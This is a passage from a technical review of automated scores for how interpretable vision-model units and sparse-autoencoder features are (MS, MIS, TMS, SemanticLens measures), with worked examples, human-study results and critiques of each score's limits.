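This works because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel out when averaged, so the average is longer when the images are more alike. Suppose two cat images both have the embedding (1, 0) and two car images both have (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5), with a squared length of 0.5, so clarity is 4/3 × (0.5 − 0.25), or 0.33. Averaging the six pairwise similarities gives the same answer, since two are 1 and four are 0. With 30 images, one average replaces 435 comparisons. The same idea works for the MS, where a weighted sum of 50,000 embeddings can replace 1.25 billion comparisons.

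To measure polysemanticity, the researchers use a standard clustering method to divide the embeddings into two groups, and add up the embeddings in each group. If the sums are *c*₁ and *c*₂, the formula reduces to

$$\text{polysemanticity}=1-\cos(c_1,c_2)$$

They reason that a unit is polysemantic if its images contain subsets with different meanings. In the example, the sums are (2, 0) for the cats and (0, 2) for the cars. These vectors are at right angles, so the polysemanticity is 1.

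A unit with four loosely related images, where every pair has a cosine similarity of 1/3, also has a clarity of 0.33. But any division of the images into two pairs gives sums with a cosine of 0.5, and so a polysemanticity of 0.5. If the images had equal weights, the Interpretability Index and the MS would both give the two units similar scores, while the polysemanticity measure would separate them.

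The group also tried measuring polysemanticity by how much clarity rises within each cluster, but this measure did worse in their user study.

The program always makes two clusters, even when a unit responds to a single concept. If half the images show dogs' faces and the other half show whole dogs on grass, the two sums will differ by an amount that depends on the foundation model. A polysemanticity above zero is therefore not enough to show that a unit responds to unrelated things.

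### Comparing images by the units they activate

The scores above depend on an outside model or on category labels to decide whether two images are alike. Filus and Pokuciński argue that this makes MS hard to compare between studies. In some encoders, most embeddings lie close to one shared direction, so even unrelated images have a high cosine similarity. This property, called anisotropy, raises the MS of every unit. When they scored SAEs with three encoders, MS was highest with CLIP, intermediate with the vision-language model BLIP2 and lowest with DINOv3. The encoders' average similarities follow the same order, and BLIP2's is 0.33.

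Their alternative, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS), needs only the SAE. It is named after the psychologist Amos Tversky, who modelled the similarity of two objects in terms of the features they share and the features only one of them has. Filus and Pokuciński treat each SAE unit as a feature and represent an image as the set of units it activates. A unit counts as active if its activation is above its average on the training data.

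For two images with sets *A* and *B*, the Tversky index is

$$\text{TI}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cap B|+\alpha|A\setminus B|+\beta|B\setminus A|}$$

The numerator counts the units that both images activate. The other two terms in the denominator count the units that only one image activates. Filus and Pokuciński set α and β to 1, which gives the Jaccard index, the number of units that both images activate divided by the number that at least one activates. The TMS of a unit is the average of this index over at most 1,000 randomly drawn pairs of images that activate it. A unit that no image activates gets a score of 0.

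Suppose the feather unit is active on two photographs. One activates units for feathers, beaks, claws and sky, and the other activates units for feathers, beaks, claws and branches. They share three units out of five, so the index is 0.6. A cat-and-car unit might be active on one photograph that also activates units for whiskers, fur and sofas, and on another that also activates units for wheels, roads and windows. These two photographs share only the cat-and-car unit out of seven, so the index is 0.14.

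The score is based on the idea that a unit with one concept tends to be active in a consistent context. Filus and Pokuciński give the example of a unit for birds' wings, which would often be active together with units for beaks and feathers. A polysemantic unit would be active with a more varied set of units.

TMS agrees well with MS where anisotropy is low. For SAEs trained on DINOv3, the rank correlation between the two scores was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 configurations. The correlation varied more for CLIP. Random sampling makes little difference to TMS, since ten repeats with 1,000 pairs gave almost identical averages for the SAE tested.

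In one example, the two scores ranked a pair of units differently. One unit's strongest images showed islands and musical instruments, and the other's showed animals, textures, boats and food. The first unit had a higher TMS (0.12) than the second (0.05), which seems right. Both had an MS of around 0.3, but the more mixed unit's was slightly higher. The researchers picked this example to show where the scores differ, so it doesn't establish which score is right more often.

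The TMS is also flawed, because it gives high scores for a consistent context, which isn't the same as a single concept. A unit that responds to stripes on zebras, shirts and fish may be clear to a person but could score poorly, because the other units active on those images would have little in common. A unit that responds to two unrelated details of the same scene could score well because the rest of the scene is always the same.

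The score also depends on how many units each image activates. Two images that both activate the scored unit share at least that unit, so the lowest possible index is 1/19 (about 0.05) if each image activates ten units and 1/127 (about 0.008) if each activates 64. A difference in TMS between a very sparse SAE and a less sparse one may therefore partly reflect this difference in the lowest possible index.

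The problem would be worse for ordinary neurons, which the score was not designed for. If every image activated a random half of them, two unrelated images would share a quarter of all neurons and activate three quarters between them, for an index of about 0.33. That is higher than the score of either unit in the example above.

Using the SAE as its own standard of similarity removes the outside encoder, but that encoder was the only part of the calculation that researchers had compared with human judgements of similarity. If an SAE groups images in ways that people don't, its TMS will reflect those groupings.

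### The scores compared

The table lists the coherence scores next to the MIS.

| Score | Images used | Negative images | Weights | How it compares images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability Index | 5 strongest | No | Equal | Colour, LPIPS or category labels |
| MS | Whole dataset | No separate set; weak images get little weight | Product of the two rescaled activations | Cosine of DINOv2 or CLIP embeddings |
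| SemanticLens clarity | 30 strongest, cropped | No | Equal | Cosine of foundation-model embeddings |
| SemanticLens polysemanticity | The same 30, in two clusters | No | Equal | 1 minus the cosine of the clusters' summed embeddings |
| TMS | Images that activate the unit above its average, up to 1,000 pairs | No | Equal | Overlap between sets of active SAE units |
| MIS | 200 strongest and 200 weakest | Yes | Equal | Cosine of DreamSim embeddings |

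## How often people agree with coherence scores

People can check a coherence score by comparing two units, looking at the images that activate each one most strongly and judging which set is more alike. Pach and colleagues did this for the MonoSemanticity score (MS) in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. They showed Mechanical Turk workers two grids, each containing a unit's 16 strongest images from ImageNet's training set, and asked, "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?"

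The study had 71 workers and 1,000 pairs of units. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority answer counted as the human choice. If the chosen set belonged to the unit with the higher MS, the researchers counted the pair as a match.

The units came from the last layer of CLIP, two SAEs trained on that layer, and one SAE trained on SigLIP. The researchers drew units at random but balanced the pairs so that small, medium and large gaps in MS were all well represented.

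### Agreement rises with the gap

The table sorts the pairs by the gap between their two scores, calculated with DINOv2 embeddings. The last two columns show how often the majority chose the unit with the higher MS, as calculated with each encoder.

| Gap in MS (DINOv2) | Pairs | Agreement with DINOv2 | Agreement with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 126 | 56% | 60% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 134 | 66% | 66% |
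| 0.2–0.3 | 116 | 71% | 74% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 125 | 81% | 82% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 116 | 85% | 87% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 114 | 93% | 87% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 122 | 94% | 94% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 84 | 96% | 96% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 63 | 100% | 100% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. Weighted by the number of pairs, they give an overall agreement of 80.6%. The main text gives 79.0% overall, with 55.7% for the narrowest gap and 93.5% for the widest, where the appendix has 100%. With 63 pairs, 93.5% is impossible, because 58 matches would be 92.1% and 59 would be 93.7%. The main text may therefore describe a slightly different version of the data.

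In both versions, people's choices are barely related to MS when two scores are close and nearly always match it when they are far apart. The true rate behind the 100% could be lower, since a rate of 97% would produce 63 matches out of 63 about one time in seven.

CLIP embeddings agreed with people slightly more often overall (81% or 82%, depending on which of the appendix's two tables we use). This lead could be due to chance. If the two encoders gave different units the higher score in a tenth of the pairs, the difference between their agreement rates would have a standard error of about 1 percentage point.

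The encoders differ more in how often people agree with them at a given gap. When two units' scores differed by 0.2 to 0.3, people agreed with the CLIP-based scores 93% of the time and with the DINOv2 scores 71% of the time. CLIP-based scores lie closer together, and almost no pair had a CLIP gap above 0.5. A difference of 0.2 between two units is therefore fairly strong evidence with CLIP and much weaker evidence with DINOv2.

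The majority vote also affects the result. If each answer independently matched the score 70% of the time, the majority of three would match it in 78% of pairs. A single person would therefore probably agree with MS less often than the majority did.

Careless answers would lower the measured agreement, because random clicking pulls it towards 50%. The workers earned 2 cents per answer, and the paper describes no attention checks like those used for IMI. Attentive people might agree with MS more often than these workers did.

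### Agreement on randomly drawn units

Balancing the pairs gave the researchers enough data at every score gap, but agreement should be lower than 79% for two units drawn at random. Most random pairs have similar scores, and people and MS agree least on those pairs.

We can estimate the figure for random pairs from the spread of scores in one of the study's SAEs. Its units have an average MS of 0.19 with DINOv2 and a standard deviation of 0.17. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the difference between two random units has a standard deviation of 0.17 × √2, or about 0.24. Then 59% of random pairs would have a gap below 0.2, compared with 26% of the pairs in the study, and about 1% would have a gap above 0.6, compared with 27% in the study.

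Multiplying each gap's share of random pairs by its agreement rate and adding up the results gives

$$0.32\times0.56+0.27\times0.66+0.19\times0.71+\dots\approx0.68$$

People would therefore agree with MS on roughly two-thirds of random pairs, where guessing would give half.

The normal distribution is an approximation. It would give about 13% of the units a negative score, but the lowest score in this SAE is 0.01. The real distribution probably has many low scores and a long tail of high ones. An exponential distribution has that shape, and with the same standard deviation it gives an estimate of 66%. Repeating the normal calculation with CLIP-based scores gives 69%, so the estimate doesn't depend much on the choice of distribution or similarity metric.

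The same assumption allows a rough comparison with the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS). If two scores are normally distributed with a correlation of *r*, they rank a random pair of units the same way with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

The MIS's correlation of 0.80 with human scores corresponds to agreement with people on about 80% of random pairs. MS agrees with people on 68%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54. Part of this difference comes from noise in the human data, since each human score in IMI uses about 30 answers and each choice here uses three. The units and the task also differed, so the difference doesn't establish that the MIS is the better score.

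### Judging likeness and predicting activation

The question in this study is very close to what MS calculates, since both concern how alike a unit's images are. In the two-choice test, participants must also apply what they notice to two new photographs. Agreement with MS is therefore good evidence that the encoder's similarity scores match people's judgments, but only indirect evidence that people can predict what a high-scoring unit responds to.

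Suppose a unit responds to the eyes of cats, statues and dolls. The images that activate it most look varied, so both MS and the workers might rate it poorly. But a participant who notices the eyes would do well on the two-choice test. MS and the workers are less likely to rate a unit too highly, because if the images that activate it most all look alike, another strongly activating image will usually resemble them too.

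The question's wording also combines two standards. Sixteen blurry close-ups of unrelated objects could look "more similar" than sixteen images of dogs in different settings, even though the dog images are more "focused on the same thing". We can't tell from the answers which standard people applied.

Workers had to choose one of the two sets, so the study can't show whether either unit was understandable. It therefore gives no MS value above which a unit counts as clear.

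The ordinary neurons in the study are another problem because their MS with DINOv2 is about 0.01, probably regardless of what their 16 strongest images show. An SAE unit paired with one of them will therefore usually score higher. People's agreement with MS on these pairs shows that they also find the SAE unit's images more alike, but not that MS can rank units within an SAE.

Pach and colleagues planned to release their data as a benchmark for new scores, and the data could be used to answer this question. The data include the human choice and both versions of MS for every pair, the 16 images for every unit, and each unit's activations on all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. A researcher could use the activations to identify the ordinary neurons, which are rarely at zero, and recalculate the agreement without them.

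The benchmark includes only the majority answer for each pair, not the three separate answers, so researchers can't measure how often people agreed with each other. This makes it unclear how close MS comes to the best possible result.

### The SemanticLens studies

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* reports separate user studies for three of its measures: clarity, polysemanticity and concept similarity (the cosine similarity between the average embeddings of two units' images). More than 218 people on Mechanical Turk did 15-minute tasks with example images from ImageNet.

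In SemanticLens, the correlations between the calculated measures and human judgements were above 0.74. A correlation of 0.74 accounts for about 55% of the variation and, by the formula above, corresponds to agreement on the ranking of about 77% of random pairs. This is higher than the estimate for MS, possibly because SemanticLens crops its images, which removes scenery that could distract people and affect the encoder's output. But the result also depends on how varied the chosen examples were and how many answers each one received, so comparing the two studies can't show that cropping helps.

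The researchers compared DINOv2 with three versions of CLIP as measures of concept similarity. Newer and more capable CLIP models matched people's judgments better. The largest CLIP encoder had no such advantage on NIGHTS, perhaps because the NIGHTS triplets test appearance within a category, whereas participants in this study compared concepts.

The researchers also asked people to pick the odd one out of three concepts. The calculated measures often found the outlier more reliably than the participants did. The researchers suggest that such measures can be more reliable than people, but they note that Mechanical Turk workers often hurry to earn more per hour.

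Outperforming hurried workers is a modest achievement. It also shows a limit of using human answers as the standard, because a low correlation could come from careless participants rather than a flaw in the measure. A task with a correct answer, like this one or the two-choice test, at least makes it possible to tell a bad score from bad human data.

### Indirect evidence for the Tversky score

Filus and Pokuciński tested the Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS) against other calculated measures, not human judgements. They compared it with MS and with how much the embeddings of the images that activate a unit vary. Units with a higher TMS tended to have less varied embeddings, with correlations as strong as −0.94.

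Good agreement with MS doesn't guarantee good agreement with people. If TMS has a correlation of 0.75 with MS, and MS has a correlation of 0.54 with human judgements, those two figures alone only place TMS's correlation with human judgements between about −0.15 and 0.96. The true value is probably well above zero, but only a human study could measure it.

The researchers also tested whether SAEs with a high average TMS are easier to edit:

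1. They trained a simple classifier to recognise the 100 categories of Mini-ImageNet from an SAE's activations.
2. For a given category, they found the units with the greatest weight in the classifier.
3. They set the top one, two, four or more of these units to zero and measured how far accuracy on that category fell.

They repeated this for 18 SAEs on each of three vision models. When they removed a single unit, the correlation between average TMS and the fall in accuracy was 0.84 for DINOv3, 0.78 for CLIP and 0.72 for BLIP2. For MS, it was 0.88, 0.72 and 0.82, in the same order. When they removed 32 units, neither score correlated significantly with the fall in accuracy for CLIP.

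These results fit the idea that high-scoring SAEs store each concept in fewer units, but they might also reflect how many units each SAE allows to be active at once. Filus and Pokuciński found that removing only a few units tended to reduce accuracy more in SAEs with fewer active units. Having fewer active units also raises the lowest possible TMS. Sparsity could therefore produce much of the correlation even if TMS measured nothing about concepts. Comparing SAEs with the same number of active units would be a better test.

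The benchmark for MS isn't enough to test TMS, because it contains activations only for the units in the user study. Computing TMS requires knowing every SAE unit that an image activates, so a researcher would have to run the original SAEs or train new ones.

### A score based on written descriptions

A coherence score can also be tested against a different kind of score that has its own human validation. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) does this by adapting a method from language models. Each image is divided into 16 patches, and a captioning model describes each patch. A language model uses the captions and activations from five images that strongly activate a unit to describe what the unit seems to respond to. It then uses this description to predict the activation of every patch in ten other images. The score is the correlation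 between the predicted and actual activations.

In a survey, 16 people did the same task for two units, one that responded to branches and one to water. Across 14 images, the language model's scores correlated with people's at 0.62. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so the agreement could be anything from slight to very good.

The researchers then calculated average scores for 27 combinations of SAE type, vision model and dataset, and found no correlation between MS and the description-based score. This may not be a real conflict with Pach's user study, because the MS values are suspiciously low, at between 0.0004 and 0.106, and closely follow how many units are active. The three types of SAE had about 50%, 20% and 0.8% of their units active. For all nine combinations of vision model and dataset, the type with the most active units had the highest MS and the type with the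 fewest had the lowest.

The published formula for MS shouldn't produce this pattern, but the one in the earlier preprint would, because it gives sparse units scores close to zero. If Chiaburu and colleagues used the preprint's formula, the lack of correlation is not evidence against the published score. This explanation is an inference from the reported values, and recalculating them with the published formula would test it.

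Scores based on descriptions also depend on the models that write and use the descriptions. With the same SAE, Chiaburu and colleagues got average scores from 0.20 to 0.35 by changing only the language model. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues tested four such scores on SAE units from two language models and concluded that choices in the procedure account for most of the variation. A low score may therefore mean that the unit is unclear or that the description is poor.

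### Text units without descriptions

Language models also have internal units, whose strongest examples are pieces of text. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) count a unit as interpretable if a person can distinguish text that activates it from text that doesn't, even without putting the difference into words. ICLR 2026 lists the paper as *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations*.

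Their main test is intruder detection. A human or a language model sees five short excerpts, four of which activate the unit, and has to find the one that doesn't. Highlighting marks the tokens (words or parts of words) that activate the unit. The intruder has random tokens highlighted, so the highlighting alone doesn't reveal it. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

The researchers choose a tenth of the unit's activation range at random and take all four activating excerpts from it. Intruder detection therefore covers weak activations as well as strong ones, unlike the standard two-choice test for images.

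The researchers took the test themselves on 105 units from SAEs trained on a small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time overall, and 78% when the excerpts came from the top of the range. They scored above 80% on a third of the units and below 30% on one in seven.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, took the same test, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. This is high, given that people saw only 10 to 20 trials per unit. With 15 trials, an estimate of a true rate of 64% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. But the human raters had designed the test, and people who have never studied SAEs might do worse or find different units easy.

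An earlier version of the paper, Paulo and Belrose (2025), also tested a method based on similarity. It works much like the MIS, but it uses excerpts instead of photographs, and its negative examples are random text that doesn't activate the unit. The table shows how well each method's scores for 56 units matched human intruder detection.

| Method | Pearson correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
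| Intruder detection by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 |
| Similarity of embeddings | 0.48 |

For comparison, the correlation between two human raters was 0.87 on a smaller set of 40 units, although they saw only three to five trials per unit. The similarity method's test differed from the one people took, which may explain part of the method's lower correlation.

Paulo and Belrose suspect that the embedding model was too small and gave too little weight to the tokens that activate the unit. Suppose a unit responds to units of measurement, and its examples mention kilograms of steel, tons of wheat and grams of sand. A person who sees the measurements highlighted will spot the pattern. But an embedding of the whole excerpt mostly reflects its topic, so these examples may have dissimilar embeddings.

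For the 2026 version, the researchers trained a larger embedding model on examples from about 300 units that had scored well on two description-based tests. The training moved the embeddings of excerpts that activate the same unit closer together, so that the model could learn what the highlighting means. Photographs present a similar difficulty when a unit responds to a small detail, and cropping might help.

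## What the scores report about models, training and sparse autoencoders

The 2023 human study covered 767 units from nine models. Zimmermann and colleagues later used the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) to score every unit in 835 models, more than 70 million units. Almost all the models come from timm, a public library of image models, and all were trained on ImageNet, at least in the final stage of training.

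### Differences between models

The models' average scores range from about 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet scores highest, which fits its reputation among researchers as unusually interpretable. Most models in the middle of the ranking have very similar averages, with larger differences at the two ends.

The clearest units score about the same in nearly every model, with the 95th percentile close to 0.95. The 5th percentile varies much more, so the models differ mainly in their least clear units.

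To see why, the researchers plotted the scores of all units in 15 models, five each with a narrow, medium and wide spread. Models with a narrow or medium spread had a single peak. Those with a wide spread tended to have a similar large peak and a smaller one just above 0.5, which is barely better than chance. A group of near-chance units could therefore explain most of the difference between models. If clear units averaged 0.90 and near-chance units averaged 0.55, a model with 3% near-chance units would average 0.89, and one with 25% would average 0.81. That difference covers most of the range across all 835 models.

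The four models with the widest spread are three versions of ResMLP and one GMixer, none of which uses convolutions or attention. The paper shows one very hard unit from each, and three of those four units come from layers that mix information between patches of the image. Judging by the layers' names, a unit there may correspond to positions in the image rather than to a visual feature. If so, there may be no pattern to recognise, and the low scores partly reflect what counts as a unit in these networks.

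### Accuracy and interpretability

More accurate models tend to have lower scores. The paper's text gives a Pearson correlation of −0.5 and a Spearman correlation of −0.55 between average MIS and ImageNet accuracy, while its figure gives −0.54 and −0.59. With either Pearson value, a linear fit on accuracy accounts for only 25% to 30% of the variation in average MIS. The researchers found no relation between MIS and the resolution of a model's input.

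The trade-off is small for the best models. The paper lists the models that no other model beats on both measures, including these five:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average MIS |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.0% | 0.904 |
| ResNet-50 with group normalisation | 81.2% | 0.901 |
| EVA-02, small | 85.7% | 0.890 |
| CAFormer-B36 | 88.1% | 0.864 |

This ResNet-50 is 12 percentage points more accurate than GoogLeNet, but its average MIS is only 0.007 lower. Two other entries in the list must be misprints. In one, a network with 82.0% accuracy has an MIS of 0.985. If that were right, it would beat GoogLeNet on both measures, and GoogLeNet wouldn't be in the list. In the other, the most accurate model has an MIS of 0.39, which is worse than guessing.

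The 2023 study found no relation between accuracy and the human scores for photographs, and *Capability ≠ Interpretability* found none between performance and human interpretability across its six models. These results don't contradict the MIS result, because small samples can easily miss a correlation of −0.5. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.67 with nine models or about 0.81 with six.

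But they don't confirm it either, and the similarity function could have produced part of the correlation. Suppose more accurate models have more units that respond to a category in any pose or setting. If DreamSim rates such varied photographs as less alike than people would, these models would get lower scores even if people understood their units equally well. A human study with a few dozen models covering the full range of accuracy could test this.

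### Layer type, depth and width

Linear layers score highest on average, followed by convolutional layers, batch normalisation and layer normalisation. Normalisation layers rescale activations to keep them in a convenient range. The differences are small but statistically significant because there are so many units.

The gap in MIS between convolution and batch normalisation is puzzling, because a batch-normalisation unit directly after a convolution should have the same MIS as the channel that feeds it. In a trained network, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a constant and adds another. This leaves the ranking of the images unchanged or, if the multiplier is negative, reverses it. Reversing the ranking swaps the positive and negative sides, which doesn't change the margin in the MIS formula.

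The gap must have another cause. Some networks normalise before they convolve, and others have convolutions but no batch normalisation. Some software also counts the activation function as part of the normalisation layer, which can change the ranking. The comparison may therefore reflect which networks use each type of layer more than the layers themselves.

Scores follow a clearer pattern with depth, starting high, falling over the first fifth of the network, rising steadily, and dropping again in the last tenth. The researchers divided the layers into 30 groups by relative depth and found a correlation of 0.85 between depth and average MIS for convolutional and linear layers. But across individual layers, Pearson's correlation is 0.38, so depth accounts for about 14% of the variation. Group normalisation layers show no trend with depth.

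Wider layers, which have more units, also tend to score higher, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. For convolutional and linear layers, Pearson's correlation between width and MIS is 0.94 across five groups but 0.26 across individual layers. For batch normalisation, the correlation across individual layers is 0.06.

Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that widening layers, instead of adding more of them, might make a model more interpretable. They warn that other factors, such as depth, could be involved. In a ResNet, for example, later layers are also wider, so comparing layers can't separate the effect of width from that of depth. Training versions of one network that differ only in width would be a better test.

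### One network during training

The MIS also makes it practical to track the interpretability of a network's units during training. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs, or passes through the training images, and scored its units after each one.

The average MIS was above chance even before training, when the network's weights were random. The images that most strongly activated these untrained units suggested that the units depended heavily on colour. This is plausible, since even a random filter can respond more to blue than to red, and photographs with similar colours often look alike.

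After one epoch, the average score had risen to about 0.93, higher than for GoogLeNet or any other fully trained model in the study. Most of the rise came from later layers, while early layers hardly improved. The average then fell over the rest of training as accuracy increased.

The researchers hypothesize that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and basic shapes because these quickly improve accuracy. Blue in an image, for instance, makes a fish more likely. People can easily understand such detectors. Later in training, they suggest, the network replaces these with more complex detectors that are more useful to it but harder to understand.

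As evidence, the paper shows the most and least activating images for a handful of units after the first and last epochs. The images share an obvious visual feature after the first epoch, but what they share is less clear after the last. The researchers chose these units from those whose scores had fallen most, so the examples illustrate the hypothesis but don't test it. A stronger test would measure how much every unit depends on colour at each epoch and check whether the units that lose this dependence are the ones whose scores fall.

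The similarity function could also explain part of the decline. DreamSim gives some weight to colour, so it may do well on colour detectors early in training and miss what a unit's images have in common later. IMI has human answers only for fully trained networks. A two-choice test on the same ResNet-50 after epochs 1 and 100 would show whether people also find the units harder later in training. Repeating the training run would also help, since the result comes from one network and one training recipe.

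### Sparse autoencoders under two scores

The MIS and the MonoSemanticity score (MS) appear to disagree about how far sparse autoencoders (SAEs) make units easier to understand.

Zimmermann and colleagues first trained standard and gated SAEs on a GoogLeNet layer with an average MIS of 0.912. Gated SAEs, which separate the decision to activate a unit from the strength of its activation, balanced sparsity and accurate reconstruction better, but neither type had a clearly higher MIS than the other or the original layer. On a ResNet-50 layer with a lower average MIS of 0.854, an SAE with ten times as many units raised the average to as much as 0.922.

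*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports much larger changes for CLIP. These are the results side by side:

| | MIS, GoogLeNet layer | MIS, ResNet-50 layer | MS with DINOv2, five CLIP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units, average | 0.912 | 0.854 | 0.01 |
| SAE units, average | About the same | 0.892 to 0.922 | 0.03 to 0.23 |
| Original units, best | Not given | Not given | 0.01 |
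| SAE units, best | Not given | Not given | 0.57 to 1.00 |

Part of the contrast comes from comparing averages with best scores. The rise from 0.01 to 1.00 is for one exceptional unit, and the average SAE unit in CLIP improves far less. For one type of SAE on CLIP's last layer, increasing the number of units from 4 to 64 times the original raised the best score from 0.78 to 1.00 but lowered the average from 0.19 to 0.13.

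A wide SAE has more chances to contain an exceptional unit. Each of its units also responds to fewer images, and a small set of images is much more likely to look alike than a large one. About 20 units are active for each of the 50,000 test images, or about a million activations. That averages about 1,300 images per unit in an SAE with 768 units, but only about 20 in one with 49,152, which is fewer than the 50 test images in a single ImageNet category.

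MS is also higher for narrow concepts. Pach and colleagues trained an SAE on photographs of plants and animals with the Matryoshka method, in which the first few units must give a rough reconstruction on their own and larger groups of units add detail. The average MS was 0.06 in the first group and 0.24 in the last. A unit that responds to all birds represents one concept, but it scores lower than a unit for parrots because its images vary more.

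The layers also differ in how many units are typically active at once, with about 75 in the GoogLeNet layer and all 1,024 in most of the CLIP layers. An SAE may have less to separate in a layer that is already fairly sparse, and a layer that starts with a score of 0.912 has little room to improve. The ResNet-50 result fits this explanation, since the gain was larger where the starting score was lower.

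The formulas for MS and MIS probably explain most of the remaining difference. Ordinary CLIP neurons are active on nearly every image, which keeps their MS close to the average similarity of the whole dataset even if the images that activate them most are clearly alike. MIS uses only the images that activate a neuron most and least, so it can give such neurons a high score. MS therefore tends to exaggerate the gain from an SAE.

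The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) may understate how interpretable SAE units are. Many SAE units have an activation of exactly zero for most images, so the negative images are chosen arbitrarily from thousands tied for the lowest activation. An SAE unit therefore usually has a pattern only among its most activating images, whereas an ordinary neuron's score can also benefit from a pattern among its least activating ones.

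Suppose an ordinary neuron gets a margin of 0.2 from its positive images and 0.2 from its negative ones. If α divides the margin, as the published scores suggest, its probability of success is σ(0.4/0.16), or 0.92. An SAE unit that gets 0.35 from its positive images and nothing from its negative ones has a probability of σ(0.35/0.16), or 0.90. The SAE unit scores lower even though its strongest images show the clearer pattern. The effect on the reported results depends on how many units have such ties and how the program breaks them.

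Both scores were higher for sparser SAEs. In the ResNet-50 layer, SAEs with about 233 active units averaged an MIS of 0.892, and those with about 41 averaged 0.922. For CLIP's last layer, the average MS rose from 0.07 with 50 active units to 0.37 with one. But the sparser SAEs reconstructed the original activations less accurately. In CLIP, the SAE with one active unit captured only 31% of the variation in the activations, compared with 75% for the one with 50.

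Sparsity could produce much of the gain in MS without the SAE learning meaningful concepts. Benson and colleagues tested this on satellite data by giving SAEs a random dictionary that stayed fixed during training. These SAEs achieved 83% to 87% of the MS gain of fully trained ones, measured from the score of a unit that is equally active everywhere. The figure may differ for CLIP, but running the same baseline there would show how much of the rise from 0.01 comes from learned concepts.

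Scoring the same CLIP layer and its SAE with both methods would resolve much of the disagreement. It would be even better to give people a two-choice test on a random sample of units from each.

### Training a model to raise its score

Zimmermann and colleagues open their paper by saying that "whatever we can measure at scale, we can optimize". They hope researchers will find a version of the MIS suitable for training interpretable models. The current version isn't suitable because it selects images by rank. A small change to the network's weights usually leaves the ranking unchanged, so the training procedure can't tell from the ranking how to adjust the weights.

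The researchers also warn that, because no automated score matches human judgement perfectly, someone might design models that do very well on the MIS but remain hard for people to understand. They describe this as setting "false goalposts", and see a safety risk if anyone mistakes a high score for proof that a model is transparent and trustworthy.

MS is easier to optimise because it weights images by activation instead of selecting them. Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, made it part of training. They first replaced the comparison of every pair of images with running totals, which give exactly the same score. For 65,536 images, this cut the calculation from about 25 minutes to 1.2 seconds. They then calculate MS on each batch of training images and add a penalty to the usual training loss:

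$$L=L_{\text{base}}+\lambda\left(1-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{k\in A}\text{MS}_k\right)$$

Here *A* is the set of units with a valid score in the batch, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty falls as the average MS rises. In one test, adding the penalty increased an SAE's training time by about 4%.

The method raised MS in 23 of the 24 combinations of dataset, vision model and SAE type. One of the largest gains was from 0.245 to 0.646, for an SAE trained on a vision transformer's activations. The share of the original variation that this SAE reconstructed fell only slightly, from 0.787 to 0.763. Adding the penalty when fine-tuning two complete vision models also raised ImageNet accuracy by up to 0.6%. Accuracy and a similarity-based score can therefore improve together, despite the negative correlation in the MIS study.

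A rise in the score that a model trains on is weak evidence by itself. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also measured class purity, the share of a unit's activating images that belong to its most common category. Purity rose for every combination of vision model and SAE type, in one case from 0.152 to 0.723. This is better evidence because the categories come from labels, not from the encoder that supplies the similarities. But units that match a labelled category score higher on purity, so a unit that responds to blue backgrounds would score low even if people understood it easily.

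The researchers also inspected example images. Without the penalty, the images that activated one SAE unit most strongly showed polar bears and ice, but those that activated it less strongly included sports and food. With the penalty, the unit responded mostly to bears at every level of activation. That would be a useful improvement, but a standard two-choice test would miss it because the query images come from the extremes of activation. People would also need to judge images that activate the unit less strongly.

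None of these checks on the SAEs requires human participants. The paper cites Pach's user study as human validation of MS, but the units in that study had not been trained to raise their MS. Agreement with people on ordinary SAE units doesn't guarantee agreement on units trained for a high score.

Training with the penalty can also raise the average score without making any unit clearer. A unit is scored only if at least two images in a batch activate it, and the average leaves out unscored units. Suppose three units score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, for an average of 0.4. If the third becomes inactive, the average rises to 0.55 although the other two haven't changed. The base loss discourages this, because the SAE still has to reconstruct the original activations. Researchers could check for it by reporting how many units stay active with and without the penalty.

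Other projects use a score to guide SAE design without training on it directly. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) proposes two new sparsity penalties and uses MS as its main measure of interpretability. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) reports an MS of 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text in one layer of a vision-language model, and suggests that single concepts are harder to learn for images. But the two scores can't be compared without a separate baseline for each.

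*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a different measure, semantic consistency. It trains an SAE to give more weight to the parts of a network that score well on this measure, then reports that the SAE's own units score better on it. This gain is hard to interpret because the same measure both guides training and is used to judge the result, so a comparison with human answers would be especially useful.

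There is better evidence for using the scores to select existing units. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose the units with the highest and lowest MIS in two networks, people found the high-scoring ones easier to interpret. Pach's group also recommends using MS to choose which units to steer, meaning to set their activations by hand to change a model's output. In their tests, steering moved a language model's one-word answers about halfway from a random match with the unit's images to a correct one. But they steered the first units in the SAE rather than the highest-scoring ones, so the tests don't show whether MS helps with the choice.

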